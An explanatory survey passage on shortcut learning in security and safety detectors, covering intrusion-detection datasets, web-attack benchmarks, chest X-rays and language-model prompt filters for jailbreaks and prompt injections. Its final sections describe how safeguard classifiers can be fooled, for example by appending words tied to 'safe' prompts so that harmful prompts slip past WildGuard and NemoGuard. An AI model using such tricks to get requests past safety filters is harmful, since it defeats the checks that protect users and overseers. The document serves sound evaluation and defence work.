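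This result is also evidence that the tree does not copy the forest accurately. The new attacks still caused large responses, so the tree's first rule should have caught them, but the forest evidently required something else as well. With about nine distinct Heartbleed examples copied many times, almost any field could have separated them from the other classes, and different trees in the forest could have used different fields.

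The experiment does not isolate timing, the most obvious explanation, because closing a connection early can also reduce its duration and packet count. A cleaner test would have changed only the timing fields in the original Heartbleed records. The new attacks do show that the forest had learned to recognise one recording of Heartbleed rather than the attack in general.

### A bit that shows where the machine was

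The third detector, nPrintML, uses the header bits of a connection's first five packets instead of hand-made features. Each bit is coded as 1, 0, or −1 if absent, which gives 4,480 features. Automated software then selects and trains a model. On CIC-IDS-2017, the model had an F1 of 0.999, and Trustee's tree matched its predictions with a fidelity of 0.999.

The top splits used bits of the time-to-live field, a counter that prevents packets from circulating forever. The sender sets it, usually to 64 on Linux and 128 on Windows, and every router on the way subtracts one. In the dataset, the attacks came from machines outside the monitored network and the harmless traffic from machines inside it.

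A single bit can reveal this difference. A packet that starts at 64 (01000000) and crosses one router arrives with 63 (00111111), and one that starts at 128 (10000000) arrives with 127 (01111111). In both cases, the third bit from the left changes from 0 to 1, and the tree splits on that bit first.

Deleting the field did not solve the problem. Jacobs and colleagues removed the time-to-live bits and other prominent fields, retraining the model each time, until only the bits for optional TCP settings were left. The model's F1 score was still 0.990. Because the data had thousands of bits and a few staged attacks, the model could always use another bit that happened to separate the classes.

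The researchers then tested the original model on about 12 hours of traffic from the University of California, Santa Barbara. They labelled the traffic with Suricata, an intrusion detection system, and took about 1,340 connections of each kind.

| Class | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 0.806 | 0.653 | 0.722 |
| Denial of service | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Port scan | 0.143 | 0.120 | 0.130 |
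| Average | 0.315 | 0.256 | 0.282 |

A campus network differs from a testbed in many ways, and Suricata's alerts are imperfect labels, so the fall from 0.999 to 0.282 cannot all be due to the time-to-live field.

In a port scan, an attacker contacts many ports to find out which services are running. Most scans in the training data consisted of a single packet, and the tree identified them by the lack of a second packet. On the campus network, most scanners also sent a second packet to cancel the connection, so the model missed most of these scans. The researchers could not have predicted this failure from the test score.

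### Kitsune and the volume of traffic

Kitsune, the fourth detector, learns only from normal traffic. Its small neural networks compress and reconstruct 115 statistics about recent packets, and it uses the size of the reconstruction error as an anomaly score. Jacobs and colleagues examined it on a recording of Mirai, malware that takes over internet-connected devices. The score never rose above about 6.9 on the harmless part but reached 14 during the attack.

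A tree with three branches reproduced these scores with an R² of 0.94. Both its splits used packet counts, one over about a minute and the other over about 1.5 seconds. The attack produced roughly six times as many packets per second as the normal traffic. Arp and colleagues had already shown that a simple statistical rule did almost as well as Kitsune on this recording.

To check the tree, Jacobs and colleagues slowed the attack by spacing out the infected devices' requests. They kept traffic below limits ranging from 10 to 90 packets per second, without reordering the packets. Kitsune's scores fell with the volume, down to the levels of normal traffic. Some harmless packets received unusually high scores, perhaps because their statistics also depended on the slowed traffic.

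This is stronger evidence than the VPN tampering, because real malware could send its requests slowly. High volume is supporting evidence for a flood, which works by overwhelming its target, but Mirai also scans for new devices to infect, and it can scan at any speed. The recording mixed a very fast scan with a flood, so Kitsune did not have to distinguish between them.

### What the surrogate cannot settle

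Jacobs and colleagues caution that one confirmed shortcut is enough to show that a detector is untrustworthy, but finding none does not show that it is sound. They studied only seven detectors because few published ones were fully reproducible, and they do not consider those seven representative. They also acknowledge that an expert has to interpret every tree, that they cannot prove a tree is not misleading, and that a second run of Trustee may produce a different one.

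In *Evaluating The Explainability of State-of-the-Art ... Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Kumar and Thing (2024) applied Trustee to Kitsune and three newer deep-learning detectors and found that it often cannot produce a faithful tree. The table gives each tree's R² before and after pruning to ten branches.

| Detector | Mirai, full tree | Mirai, pruned | CIC-IDS-2017, full tree | CIC-IDS-2017, pruned |
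|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitsune | 0.786 | 0.721 | 0.843 | 0.919 |
| ENIDrift | 0.715 | about 0 | 0.929 | 0.53 |
| HorusEye | −1.365 | about 0 | −0.956 | −0.018 |
| HELAD | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

On the Mirai data, the pruned trees for ENIDrift and HorusEye had a single node, so they gave every packet the same score. HELAD's full tree had 26,289 nodes but explained none of the variation. An exact zero in all four tests looks more like a technical fault than a property of HELAD, especially since Kumar and Thing had to modify the detectors' code to work with Trustee.

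Kumar and Thing's results for Kitsune also differ from the original ones. They obtained a fidelity of 0.786 for the full tree and 0.697 with three branches, while Jacobs and colleagues reported 0.99 and 0.94. The original study used a balanced sample of 300,000 packets, which may account for some of the gap. The original tree used only packet counts, while the later one used mainly correlations between packet sizes, along with one packet count. Many of Kitsune's 115 statistics overlap, so trees can copy the same scores using different ones.

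Kumar and Thing also ran the slowed-attack test on the three newer detectors. HorusEye's scores fell, though less than Kitsune's had in the original study. HELAD's scores barely changed, and ENIDrift's showed no clear pattern. A packet count was the top field in HELAD's tree, so an analyst who trusted the tree would have expected a large drop. The tampering was informative about HELAD even though the surrogate tree had failed.

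They also compared Trustee with SHAP. For the records in one branch of a tree, they calculated what share of the branch's fields SHAP also ranked highly. The average over three branches was 0.381 for HorusEye, 0.167 for Kitsune and 0 for ENIDrift. Kumar and Thing concluded that the two methods agreed for HorusEye and conflicted for the others.

The figures do not support that contrast. Kitsune's three scores (0.4, 0.6 and 0.1) average 0.367, almost the same as HorusEye's. Agreement with HorusEye's tree also means little, because that tree did not match the detector. And if several fields carry the same signal, Trustee and SHAP can select different fields without either being wrong about the signal.

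Trustee is still in use. Fu (2026), for example, applied it and SHAP to a detector of attacks on in-car networks. *Building Transparency in Deep Learning-Powered Network Traffic Classification* (2025) presents another tool, Traffic-Explainer, which explains both single decisions and whole classes. Cherepanov and colleagues, who have tested explanations with network specialists, find that someone who knows the protocols must still judge whether an influential field is meaningful.

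Several members of the Trustee team later tried to remove shortcuts by changing the training data. *In Search of netUnicorn* (Beltiukov, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) describes their method. They use a surrogate tree to find a suspected shortcut, collect new traffic from real networks in which the shortcut should not hold, retrain the detector, and repeat. For Heartbleed, this would mean recording attacks with many different connection times. The researchers do not guarantee that the final detector will work elsewhere, since each round can remove only the shortcuts that someone has noticed.

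*Bias in the Shadows* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) criticizes tools such as Trustee for depending on the particular classifier and explanation method. Its alternative, BiasSeeker, measures how strongly each packet field is associated with the label before anyone trains a model, and people then judge whether the association makes sense. This avoids relying on an unfaithful surrogate and could have flagged several shortcuts in the VPN data at once. But it cannot show which of them a given detector uses, so an analyst would still have to tamper with the inputs to find out.

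## Auditing the data: can the label be predicted without the content?

Unlike a surrogate tree, which needs a finished detector, an audit of the data needs only the labelled examples. The most direct audit is a content-blind baseline, a classifier that gets everything except the content field. If it can predict the label, a detector trained on the same data could also predict it without the content, so a high test score would not show that the detector uses the content.

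### One byte of a simulated packet

An early case is the DARPA 1999 data, which MIT's Lincoln Laboratory produced to compare intrusion detection systems. Software on a few machines imitated the traffic of hundreds of users and thousands of hosts, and the laboratory staged 244 attacks on the network. Some weeks contained no attacks, so a system could learn normal traffic and raise an alarm at anything new. The top four of the 18 systems tested caught 40% to 55% of the attacks within their scope when limited to 100 false alarms.

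Mahoney and Chan (2003), in *An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratories Evaluation Data*, tried the same test with a detector that they said "could not possibly work". It reads a single byte from the header of the first packet of each incoming connection and raises an alarm if that byte's value never occurred in training. They then mixed the simulated traffic with an equal number of hours of real traffic from a university server and ran the detector again. The table gives some of the results for 177 attacks.

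| Byte examined | Simulated traffic: attacks caught / false alarms | Mixed traffic: attacks caught / false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Sender's address, third byte | 79 / 43 | 0 / 0 |
| Sender's address, first byte | 64 / 41 | 4 / 0 |
| Time-to-live | 24 / 4 | 5 / 43 |
| Window size, high byte | 15 / 2 | 7 / 112 |
| Header size | 15 / 2 | 0 / 5 |

A rule that used only one byte of the sender's address caught 45% of the attacks, about as many as the best systems did. Many of these attacks were on public web and mail servers, where a new visitor is no cause for suspicion. The rule worked because the simulated connections came from only 29 addresses, while the university server received connections from 24,924. In the mixed traffic, the rule still caught only one attack, which fakes its address from ranges not assigned to anyone, and such an address is a sound reason for an alarm.

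The time-to-live values differed because of the simulated network's layout. According to KDnuggets (2007), a data-mining newsletter, all the malicious packets had a value of 126 or 253, and almost all the harmless ones had 127 or 254. That would be the same one-router difference that nPrintML detected in newer data. "All" may be too strong, since the one-byte rule for this field caught only 24 attacks.

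Real detectors benefited from these artefacts too. Mahoney and Chan ran PHAD, a detector that monitors 34 header fields, and judged whether the field that triggered each detection was related to the attack. PHAD caught 76 attacks on simulated traffic, 31 of them for a plausible reason, and 25 on mixed traffic, 19 of them for a plausible reason. The share of plausible detections rose from 41% to 76%, but their number fell, so the added traffic did more than remove artefacts. The added traffic also came from one server with one address, so mixing it in could not correct artefacts in the destination address.

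### Broken records in CIC-IDS-2017

Later datasets were meant to be more realistic. One of them is CIC-IDS-2017, the collection of staged attacks from which Jacobs and colleagues' Heartbleed detector and nPrintML learned their shortcuts. In *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset* (2021), Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen examined the recorded traffic and the code that had turned it into records. They rebuilt or relabelled more than 20% of the records.

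The largest error was in how the software handled the end of a connection. Each side sends a closing packet when it has finished, but the software ended the record at the first of the two. The leftover packets, usually only two, became a separate record with the same label as the original connection. These fragments made up 25.9% of the dataset. They contained no attack content, but they differed between attack tools. A random forest could distinguish the fragments of different attacks by header length, packet count, minimum segment size and initial window size (the amount of data a machine will accept at first).

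The labels were also flawed, because the dataset's creators labelled every connection between an attacking machine and its victim during a given period as an attack, whatever it contained. For example, infected machines' attempts to reach their controller were refused two times out of three, but were still labelled as attacks. The forest therefore learned to recognise botnet traffic by reset packets, which abort a connection, so it was detecting failed connections.

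Engelen and colleagues repaired the records and, for their tests, relabelled attack connections as harmless if the initiator sent no data. The forest's F1 rose from 0.60 to 0.99 for botnet traffic and from 0.77 to 0.95 for password guessing on websites. The average over all classes hid the errors. It was 0.99 before and after, because the harmless class is much larger than the others. The repair may also have introduced a new artefact. In the corrected data, the absence of a reset packet became an important sign of botnet traffic, probably because the relabelling had removed failed connections from that class.

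Some faults were in the attacks themselves. One flooding tool was supposed to hold web server connections open for about two minutes, but the outdated version used in the dataset signaled the server to close them. A detector that used duration would have learned the wrong durations for that attack. Engelen and colleagues also found errors in how records were built in CSE-CIC-IDS2018, the successor dataset on which Hossan and colleagues ranked duration as the top feature. *Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets* (Liu, Engelen and colleagues, 2022) then critically reviewed both datasets.

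### One comparison is often enough

Testing how well a very simple classifier does is quicker than reading code and packets by hand. In *Castles Built on Sand*, a 2023 study of 17 security datasets, D'hooge, Verkerken and colleagues first deleted fields that earlier work had identified as shortcuts in several of the datasets. They then gave each remaining field one rule with one comparison, such as whether the window size exceeds a threshold. They also averaged the outputs of all the rules that did better than chance.

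| Dataset | Best single comparison, AUROC | Average of the rules, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| USB-IDS-1, floods that disable a server | 0.999 | 0.997 |
| CIC-IDS-2017 as corrected by Engelen and colleagues, floods from many machines | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| Combined collection of several datasets, floods from many machines | 0.728 | 0.842 |
| NSL-KDD, a revised version of data from 1998 | 0.819 | 0.929 |
| CTU-13 and CIDDS-001 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

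The corrections to CIC-IDS-2017 made the labels more accurate but left some attacks trivially easy to separate. In USB-IDS-1, the best field for separating attacks was the initial window size. Mahoney and Chan had found that a single machine tends to send the same window size, so a rule based on it may only recognise the attackers' machines.

D'hooge and colleagues blame a lack of variety. When they combined the floods from three datasets, the score of the best single comparison dropped from nearly perfect to 0.728. They had also removed more of the suspect fields from the combined data, so variety may not explain the whole drop. NSL-KDD is old and simulated, but its test set contains attacks that are absent from the training set, which probably made it harder than some of its successors.

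As with a very small surrogate tree, a high score can mean either an artefact or an attack that really is easy to detect. A score of 0.5 doesn't guarantee clean data either, because a single threshold can't isolate values in the middle of a range. It would miss an attack tool that always sent exactly 412 bytes if harmless requests were both shorter and longer.

### Scoring every field against the label

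BiasSeeker, the tool by Wang and colleagues, avoids the threshold problem by measuring any kind of association between a field and the label. It extracts every field from the recorded packets, removes constant and trivial ones, and ranks the rest by adjusted mutual information. Mutual information extends information gain, the drop in uncertainty about the label Y, to a field X with any number of values:

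I(X; Y) = sum over all values x and y of P(x, y) log [P(x, y) / (P(x) P(y))]

The adjusted version subtracts what a field would score by chance and scales the result so that 1 is the maximum:

AMI = (I − E[I]) / (max{H(X), H(Y)} − E[I])

Here H is the uncertainty of the field or the label on its own, and E[I] is the average mutual information after random shuffling.

In a set of 1,000 requests, half of them malicious, a unique serial number for each request has 1 bit of mutual information with the label. This is the maximum for two equally common labels, and the serial number reaches it because each number occurs with only one label. It would still have 1 bit if the labels were shuffled, so its adjusted mutual information (AMI) is 0. A yes/no duration feature that matches the label 95% of the time has an AMI of about 0.71.

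The scaling can give a perfect predictor a low score when a detector has only two classes. Suppose a field has 100 equally common values, 50 of which occur only in malicious requests and 50 only in harmless ones. The field predicts the label perfectly, but its own uncertainty of 6.6 bits makes the denominator large, so its AMI is only about 0.14. Duration, which is less reliable, would rank far above it. The effect is smaller in many of the datasets Wang and colleagues examined, which have dozens of classes and therefore more uncertainty in the label.

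A person then sorts the top fields into three types, each with its own follow-up.

| Type | Examples | Why the field can predict the label | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-leakage identifiers | Addresses, ports, the server name sent at the start of an encrypted connection | Dataset creators often use them to assign the labels | Usually remove them |
| Relative artefacts | Sequence numbers, timestamps | They count up from a starting value specific to a machine or session | Replace them with differences and see how far the AMI falls |
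| Task-agnostic fields | Window size, checksum, time-to-live | They reflect the network or the packet's construction more than the application | Compare their distribution on different networks |

Wang and colleagues illustrate the last check with recordings of the same applications on a fast, stable network and on a slow one that lost packets. They measured how much each field's distribution differed between the two networks, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions. The divergence was 2.36 for window size but 0.06 for packet length. A detector that relied on window size could easily fail on a slower connection.

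Wang and colleagues applied BiasSeeker to 19 public datasets covering VPN traffic, malware and encrypted applications. Addresses and ports ranked near the top in all three groups. In the malware data, replacing timestamps with time differences lowered the AMI sharply, which suggests that the raw timestamps mostly identified recording sessions. The drop was smallest in the VPN data. The researchers do not recommend deleting every field with a high score. For instance, a server name is a reasonable clue to which application is running, but a weak clue to malware because malware writers can change it.

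To test whether models used the suspect fields, the researchers hid these fields in six of the datasets and measured the accuracy of a neural network and a decision tree. Hiding addresses and ports lowered the accuracy of both models on all six. On one VPN dataset, replacing addresses and ports with random values reduced the network's accuracy from 88.5% to 78.2%. The researchers report that hiding server names also lowered accuracy consistently, but in their own figures for another VPN dataset, blanking the server name raised the network's accuracy from 96.2% to 97.8%.

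### Fields that predict the label only together

Wang and colleagues justify ranking fields one at a time by claiming, incorrectly, that any field a model exploits as a shortcut must share some information with the label, so I(X; Y) > 0. In this invented recording of 1,000 requests, neither field is informative by itself.

| Duration | Reply | Malicious | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| short | large | 250 | 0 |
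| short | small | 0 | 250 |
| long | large | 0 | 250 |
| long | small | 250 | 0 |

This is the exclusive-or pattern again. Each field has zero mutual information with the label, and BiasSeeker would rank both at the bottom, but a model that combines them is right every time. If reply sizes on a new network had nothing to do with malware, the model's accuracy would fall to 50%.

A forest may well fail to learn such a shortcut, but other combinations are easier to learn. Suppose a log records the start and end time of each connection but not its duration, and an attack tool always disconnects after five seconds, while ordinary connections last less than one. If the attacks are spread evenly over the week, neither time alone helps much in predicting the label, but their difference separates the classes perfectly, and even a linear model can compute it. BiasSeeker calculates some differences,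 but only in a later step, for fields that the ranking has already flagged.

Even if the claim were true, it would not be enough, because a field can have some mutual information with the label without ranking near the top. The ranking still takes little computation and finds many of the obvious shortcuts. But with 100 fields, there are 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples to check, so it is more practical to train a content-blind baseline on all the auxiliary fields at once. This baseline can find combinations without anyone listing them, provided that its type of model can learn them.

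### Web attacks that share one template

Kisielewicz, Kędziora and Nguyen (2026), in *Escalate or Close*, used a content-blind baseline to check a public benchmark before testing detectors on it. They studied systems in which a fast model reads every web request and escalates suspicious ones to a slower, more expensive examination. Their data came from open-appsec's comparison of web application firewalls, which block malicious requests. That project recorded about a million harmless requests by using 692 real websites and took its attack strings, or payloads, from a public collection.

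The benchmark's software sent every payload as the value of a parameter called "p" on a site's front page. The baseline received the method (such as GET or POST), content type, host, path and parameter names, but no parameter values, so it had no access to the payloads. It still separated attacks from harmless requests with an AUROC of 1.000. This doesn't necessarily invalidate the firewall comparison that open-appsec built the benchmark for, but a detector trained on these requests could get a perfect score by learning this request format.

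To fix this, the researchers inserted each payload into a real request in place of one parameter's value. These invented examples show the difference.

| Request | Address, without the host |
|---|---|
| Harmless | /search?q=shoes&page=2 |
| Attack in the original benchmark | /?p=ATTACK |
| Attack after splicing | /search?q=ATTACK&page=2 |

They used a hash of the payload to choose the request and the parameter, which made the choice effectively random. They also dropped harmless requests without parameters, because every spliced attack has at least one, so a request with none would have been recognizable as harmless. On the new data, the baseline's AUROC was 0.496, no better than guessing.

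Splicing makes the attacks less realistic in other ways. A payload meant to open a file on the server may end up in a search box, and spliced attacks lack the sequences and headers that real attacks often have. Some of what splicing removes could be supporting evidence, since an attack on a known flaw in an administration page has to request that page. Kisielewicz and colleagues gave up that information so that detectors in their test could recognize an attack only by its payload.

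### Benign twins

Splicing does not suit complete exploits, which often need a particular path and set of parameters to work, so the researchers built a second test from the templates of nuclei, an open-source scanner that checks websites for known flaws. The test contains exploits for 423 vulnerabilities with identifiers from 2025 and 2026. Its requests include administration paths, random tokens and addresses for the attacked server to call back, so they differ from ordinary browsing in shape as well as content.

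To measure how much the shape contributed, Kisielewicz and colleagues made benign twins of 62 exploit requests by replacing the attack in each with a legitimate value, such as a search term or a user name, and leaving everything else unchanged. This is the reverse of the tampering experiments with Trustee, which changed the auxiliary fields and kept the attack. A detector that judges only the payload should escalate the exploit and let the twin through.

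The detectors in the next table include Jev and Clef, two commercial models that answer a yes/no question about an input with a probability, and Qwen2.5-7B, a small open language model. The researchers used all three without further training. The Core Rule Set is a widely available collection of hand-written rules. ModernBERT is a small transformer, and the n-gram model counts short character sequences. The researchers trained both on known attacks. The models in the last three rows also trained on 2,190 older exploits from the same scanner. Every model's threshold would escalate about 5% of ordinary harmless traffic.

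| Detector | Recent exploits escalated | The 62 exploit requests | Their benign twins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 98% | 100% | 37% |
| Clef | 97% | 98% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 82% | 84% | 2% |
| Core Rule Set | 66% | 74% | 2% |
| ModernBERT | 68% | 67% | 1% |
| ModernBERT with older exploits | 99% | 100% | 89% |
| N-gram model with older exploits | 94% | 87% | 52% |
| Content-blind baseline with older exploits | 93% | 100% | 100% |

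Jev escalated more than a third of the twins, although they contained no attack. Because there were only 62 twins, the true rate for such requests could plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 49%. Jev's lead disappears when the escalation rate on twins is subtracted from the rate on exploits, which leaves Jev with 63 points, the rule set with 73 and Qwen2.5-7B with 82.

Jev still took the payload into account. It scored every exploit higher than its twin, which the rule set did not do. The problem was the threshold, which the researchers had set using ordinary browsing and which was too low for harmless requests with an unusual shape. The shape may also provide some supporting evidence, because ordinary visitors rarely send requests that look like a scanner's. Whether 37% is a fault depends on whether the detector is meant to find all scanning or only requests that contain an attack.

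After training on older exploits, ModernBERT escalated 99% of the recent exploits but also 89% of the twins. A version trained without the older exploits escalated 2% of the twins. The content-blind baseline, which receives no parameter values, escalated 93% of the recent exploits when it was also trained on the older ones. A score in the nineties on the recent exploits is therefore not evidence that a model has learned anything about attacks.

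One easily identified cue was the scanner's own callback domain. The scanner's templates all use it in exploits that trick a server into contacting an address the attacker chooses. The n-gram model escalated 94% of these exploits, and 63% after Kisielewicz and colleagues replaced the callback domain with one belonging to the attacked site.

The 62 twins represent only exploits whose attack is in a parameter. If the attack is an uploaded file, or a request for a page without logging in, there is no single value to replace to make a twin.

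### One client and three spaces

The same researchers audited two other collections of web attacks. SR-BH 2020 comes from a honeypot, a server that exists only to attract attackers. A single client sent 503,747 (93%) of its 542,991 distinct requests, and this client's traffic included a run of an automated vulnerability scanner. Of the client's requests labelled "normal", 46.1% contained an attack payload, compared with 2.8% for all other clients. A random split would put this client's requests in both the training and the test data, so a model could do well by reproducing the labelling errors for one scanner. Kisielewicz and colleagues decided not to use SR-BH 2020.

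The flaw in the other collection, from a 2007 competition at the ECML/PKDD conference, is in the content field. In four of the six main types of attack, 70% to 99% of the requests contain a run of at least three encoded spaces, while only 0.1% of the harmless requests do. When the researchers trained detectors on all but one type and tested them on the type left out, the n-gram model still escalated at least 79% of the attacks, whichever type it was. This result is less impressive because the types have the spaces in common.

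On the same dataset, Jev escalated only 10% of attacks on directory services. The dataset's harmless requests are artificial and contain odd characters, and Jev gave 92% of them a probability above 0.5 of being attacks. Models that had learned the dataset's peculiarities did better than a model that had not trained on it. A flawed dataset can therefore rank detectors wrongly as well as inflate their scores.

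### Shortcuts that only some models take

An audit shows that the data permit a shortcut, but two models trained on the same data may not both use it. In the spliced requests, for example, the benchmark's software writes certain characters as codes, such as "%28" for an opening parenthesis, where a browser usually leaves them unchanged. Such codes appear in 0.2% of the harmless test requests but in 67% to 100% of the payloads in four of the seven attack families. The content-blind baseline could not detect this problem because the codes are inside the parameter values.

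Kisielewicz and colleagues decoded the values so that the codes no longer revealed the attacks, then retrained the n-gram model and ModernBERT. As before, they tested each model on a family of attacks absent from its training data.

| Attacks escalated | N-gram model, original | N-gram model, decoded | ModernBERT, original | ModernBERT, decoded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripts injected into web pages | 88% | 15% | 98% | 99.8% |
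| Commands for the server to run | 86% | 14% | 98% | 97.8% |

The n-gram model depended almost entirely on the codes, while ModernBERT, which could also have used them, did just as well without them. An auditor who had found the codes but tested neither model could not have predicted this difference. ModernBERT's figures are averages over three training runs before decoding and come from a single run after it, but the difference between the two models is far too large for that to matter.

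The example also shows that a clean result may miss shortcuts in other parts of the data. An AUROC of 0.496 showed that the baseline could not predict the label from the method, host, path and parameter names, but the data still contained a strong shortcut elsewhere. A high AUROC does not show that a particular detector uses the shortcut. Testing this requires an experiment such as benign twins, or data from another source.

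## Tests on data from another source: prompt filters, medical scans, generated images and synthetic speech

If a signal predicted the label only because of how one source collected its data, a detector that relies on it should do worse on data from another source, even if no one has identified the signal. An audit, by contrast, depends on which fields someone chose to check.

### Leaving one source out

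Researchers usually take data from several sources, such as datasets, hospitals or recording sessions. They train the detector on all but one source, test it on the one left out, and repeat until every source has been the test set. This is a source-disjoint split, because no source supplies both training and test examples. They then compare the result with the score from an ordinary random split, in which every source appears in both the training and test sets.

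Whenever sources differ in their share of positive examples, a detector can score better on a random split by recognising the source. Suppose two hospitals each supply 1,000 chest X-rays, and 300 patients at the first have pneumonia but only 20 at the second. A program that recognises the hospital and scores every X-ray from the first above every X-ray from the second gets an AUROC of 0.76 without using any information about the lungs.

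In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech and colleagues (2018) found a stronger version of this effect in real data. They trained a neural network on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), and also tested it on X-rays from Indiana University.

| Method | Test X-rays | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Mount Sinai and NIH together | 0.931 |
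| Network | Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| Network | NIH only | 0.733 |
| Network | Indiana, left out of training | 0.815 |
| Ranking by each hospital's pneumonia rate | Mount Sinai and NIH together | 0.861 |

The network did about as well in Indiana as among the patients of either training hospital, so the fall from 0.931 to 0.815 does not show that it lost much of its skill. The combined score was high largely because pneumonia was much more common at one training hospital than at the other, and that difference was no help in Indiana. Computing scores separately for each hospital would have shown this before anyone collected outside data.

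Networks trained at a single hospital could not use that difference, yet some of them also did worse elsewhere. One trained at Mount Sinai scored 0.802 there but only 0.717 at the NIH. Its score of 0.756 in Indiana was not significantly lower than its score at Mount Sinai.

If a detector's score falls on data from a new source, the random split overstated how well it would do there, but the cause remains unclear. The new source may have fainter signs of disease, less accurate labels or different equipment, and nPrintML's large drop on campus traffic had several such explanations. If a second detector keeps its score on the same new data, the cases there are not simply too hard. Altering a suspected signal can then show whether the failing detector uses it. A detector whose score holds steady may still rely on a shortcut, because both sources can share the process that created it.

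### Prompt filters that recognise the dataset

Companies that run language models often use a filter to block malicious text, such as a request for dangerous information, a jailbreak (a prompt that tries to get the model to ignore its safety rules), or a prompt injection (an instruction planted in an email or web page that the model reads during a task). The filter's content field is the instruction itself, and the auxiliary signal is any layout or style in the prompt that reveals where the example came from.

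In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) combined 18 public datasets, about 105,000 prompts in total, into 17 sources. Six sources contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so recognising any of these eleven was enough to know the label. The prompt filter was a linear classifier whose inputs were the internal values of Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model, at the end of the user's message.

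The filter had an AUROC of 0.996 with random splits and 0.912 on left-out sources. Fomin repeated the test with three other language models and got at least 0.998 with random splits and between 0.829 and 0.920 on left-out sources. Some of this gap may come from pooling the scores of 17 separately trained classifiers. If those scores were not on a common scale, the pooled AUROC would be low even if each classifier ranked its own prompts well.

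However, a working filter has a fixed threshold, and its error rates also rose when Fomin left out a source. The following figures are for Llama-3.1-8B. The two results columns use different samples from each dataset, so small differences between them mean little.

| Dataset | Type of error | Dataset also in training | Dataset left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enron business emails, all harmless | False alarms | 0.8% | 17.4% |
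| Mosscap, attempts to extract a password | Missed attacks | 0.5% | 20.6% |
| Jayavibhav, half malicious | Both | 5.5% | 30.9% |
| SafeGuard, 30% malicious | Both | 2.1% | 3.3% |

The filter therefore made both kinds of error, depending on which prompts were unfamiliar. Accuracy also fell by an average of 12.5 points on five datasets that contained both labels, so single-label datasets don't account for the whole problem. Results with one language model also didn't predict results with another. The Llama-based filter caught 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent, a collection of injections placed in the output of software tools, but a filter using the small model Qwen-3.5-2B caught none.

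Testing on a left-out dataset can still overstate how well a detector handles a new source if the training data includes a similar dataset. AdvBench and HarmBench, for example, are separate datasets, but both consist of harmful requests. The filter caught about 71% of these requests when Fomin left one dataset at a time out of training, and about 45% when both were left out.

### Do shortcuts explain the gap?

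To look for a cause, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a language model's internal values as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. People can usually interpret these features more easily than the original values. Fomin then calculated how much of each feature's weight in the classifier survived when a dataset was missing:

retention = the lowest value, over all datasets, of (weight without the dataset) / (weight with all datasets)

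A retention near 1 means that the feature's weight did not depend on any one dataset. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 had a retention below one half. One of these was active much more often on malicious prompts than on harmless ones, and so looked sound, but it kept only 3% of its weight without the Jayavibhav dataset. The cut-off of one half is arbitrary, and other reasonable choices put the share of such features between 14% and 56%.

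A classifier using the same features also identified a prompt's dataset 96.6% of the time, so the information needed for a shortcut was easy to find. But deleting the 14 suspect features changed the AUROC by only 0.1 points, probably because other features carried the same information. Fomin does not claim that shortcuts caused the gap.

Another experiment removed the 16 directions in the model's internal values that best identified the dataset. Accuracy rose by 21.4 points on LLMail, a set of injections in emails, but fell by 34.4 points on InjecAgent. On average, the filter did slightly worse. Removing randomly chosen directions had almost no effect, so the dataset's identity and the evidence of an attack must partly overlap. This is plausible because some attacks tend to arrive in a particular format. For example, an instruction in the output of a shopping tool is more suspicious than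 the same words typed by a user, so the format is supporting evidence of an attack.

Fomin also tested ready-made filters on these prompts. One from ProtectAI flagged 4.2% of the harmless prompts but caught only 8% of the injections hidden in other data. One from Deepset caught nearly all of those injections but flagged 82.4% of the harmless prompts, far too many for practical use. These results do not show what either filter had learned.

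### Question words and commands

*Shortcut Learning in Safety* (Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues, 2025) examined safeguard models, which are language models trained to classify prompts as safe or harmful. The content is the user's intention, and the auxiliary signal is the presence of particular words. Much of the training data is synthetic. The harmless examples are typically questions, such as how to beat a video game level, while the harmful ones tend to be commands, such as an instruction to write a post shaming a teenager.

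The researchers scored each word w in the training data of the WildGuard model by its association with a label y:

LMI(w, y) = p(w, y) × log [p(y | w) / p(y)]

LMI stands for local mutual information. The logarithm is positive if the word makes the label more likely, and the factor in front gives common words more weight. The five words or symbols most strongly associated with safe prompts were "?", "I", "What", "How" and "can".

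Tasawong and colleagues then took up to 100 words associated with harmful prompts and strung them together at random. The strings had no meaning, so a filter should have let them through. WildGuard and another safeguard model, NemoGuard, flagged these strings more often as they got longer, and more often than strings of randomly chosen words.

Words associated with safe prompts caused the opposite error, making the filters miss harmful prompts. The researchers appended up to 100 of these words to each of 683 harmful prompts from OR-Bench, a benchmark of prompts that filters tend to block wrongly. NemoGuard then let 135 through and WildGuard let 20 through. Judging by the models' recall on the same benchmark, about 40 and 5 would have got through without the added words. An attacker could use this method even though the added words would look odd to a person, because only the filter has to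 be fooled.

Harmless prompts also caused false alarms in ordinary tests when they used words associated with the harmful label. One example is a request to create a social media campaign about obesity, which is phrased as a command. The next table gives WildGuard's results on several benchmarks and the share of words in the harmless prompts that were associated with each label.

| Benchmark | Words associated with "safe" | Words associated with "harmful" | Precision | Recall |
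|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 29.4% | 13.2% | 98.4% | 91.5% |
| WildGuardTest | 17.5% | 27.6% | 92.6% | 85.1% |
| JailbreakBench | 3.7% | 31.2% | 68.8% | 99.0% |
| ToxicChat | 10.7% | 23.8% | 57.4% | 91.2% |
| OR-Bench | 14.6% | 29.8% | 39.9% | 99.2% |

In the training data, the two shares for harmless prompts were 33.0% and 16.5%. Precision was highest on XSTest, which has nearly the same mix. On OR-Bench, WildGuard flagged about three harmless prompts for every two harmful ones.

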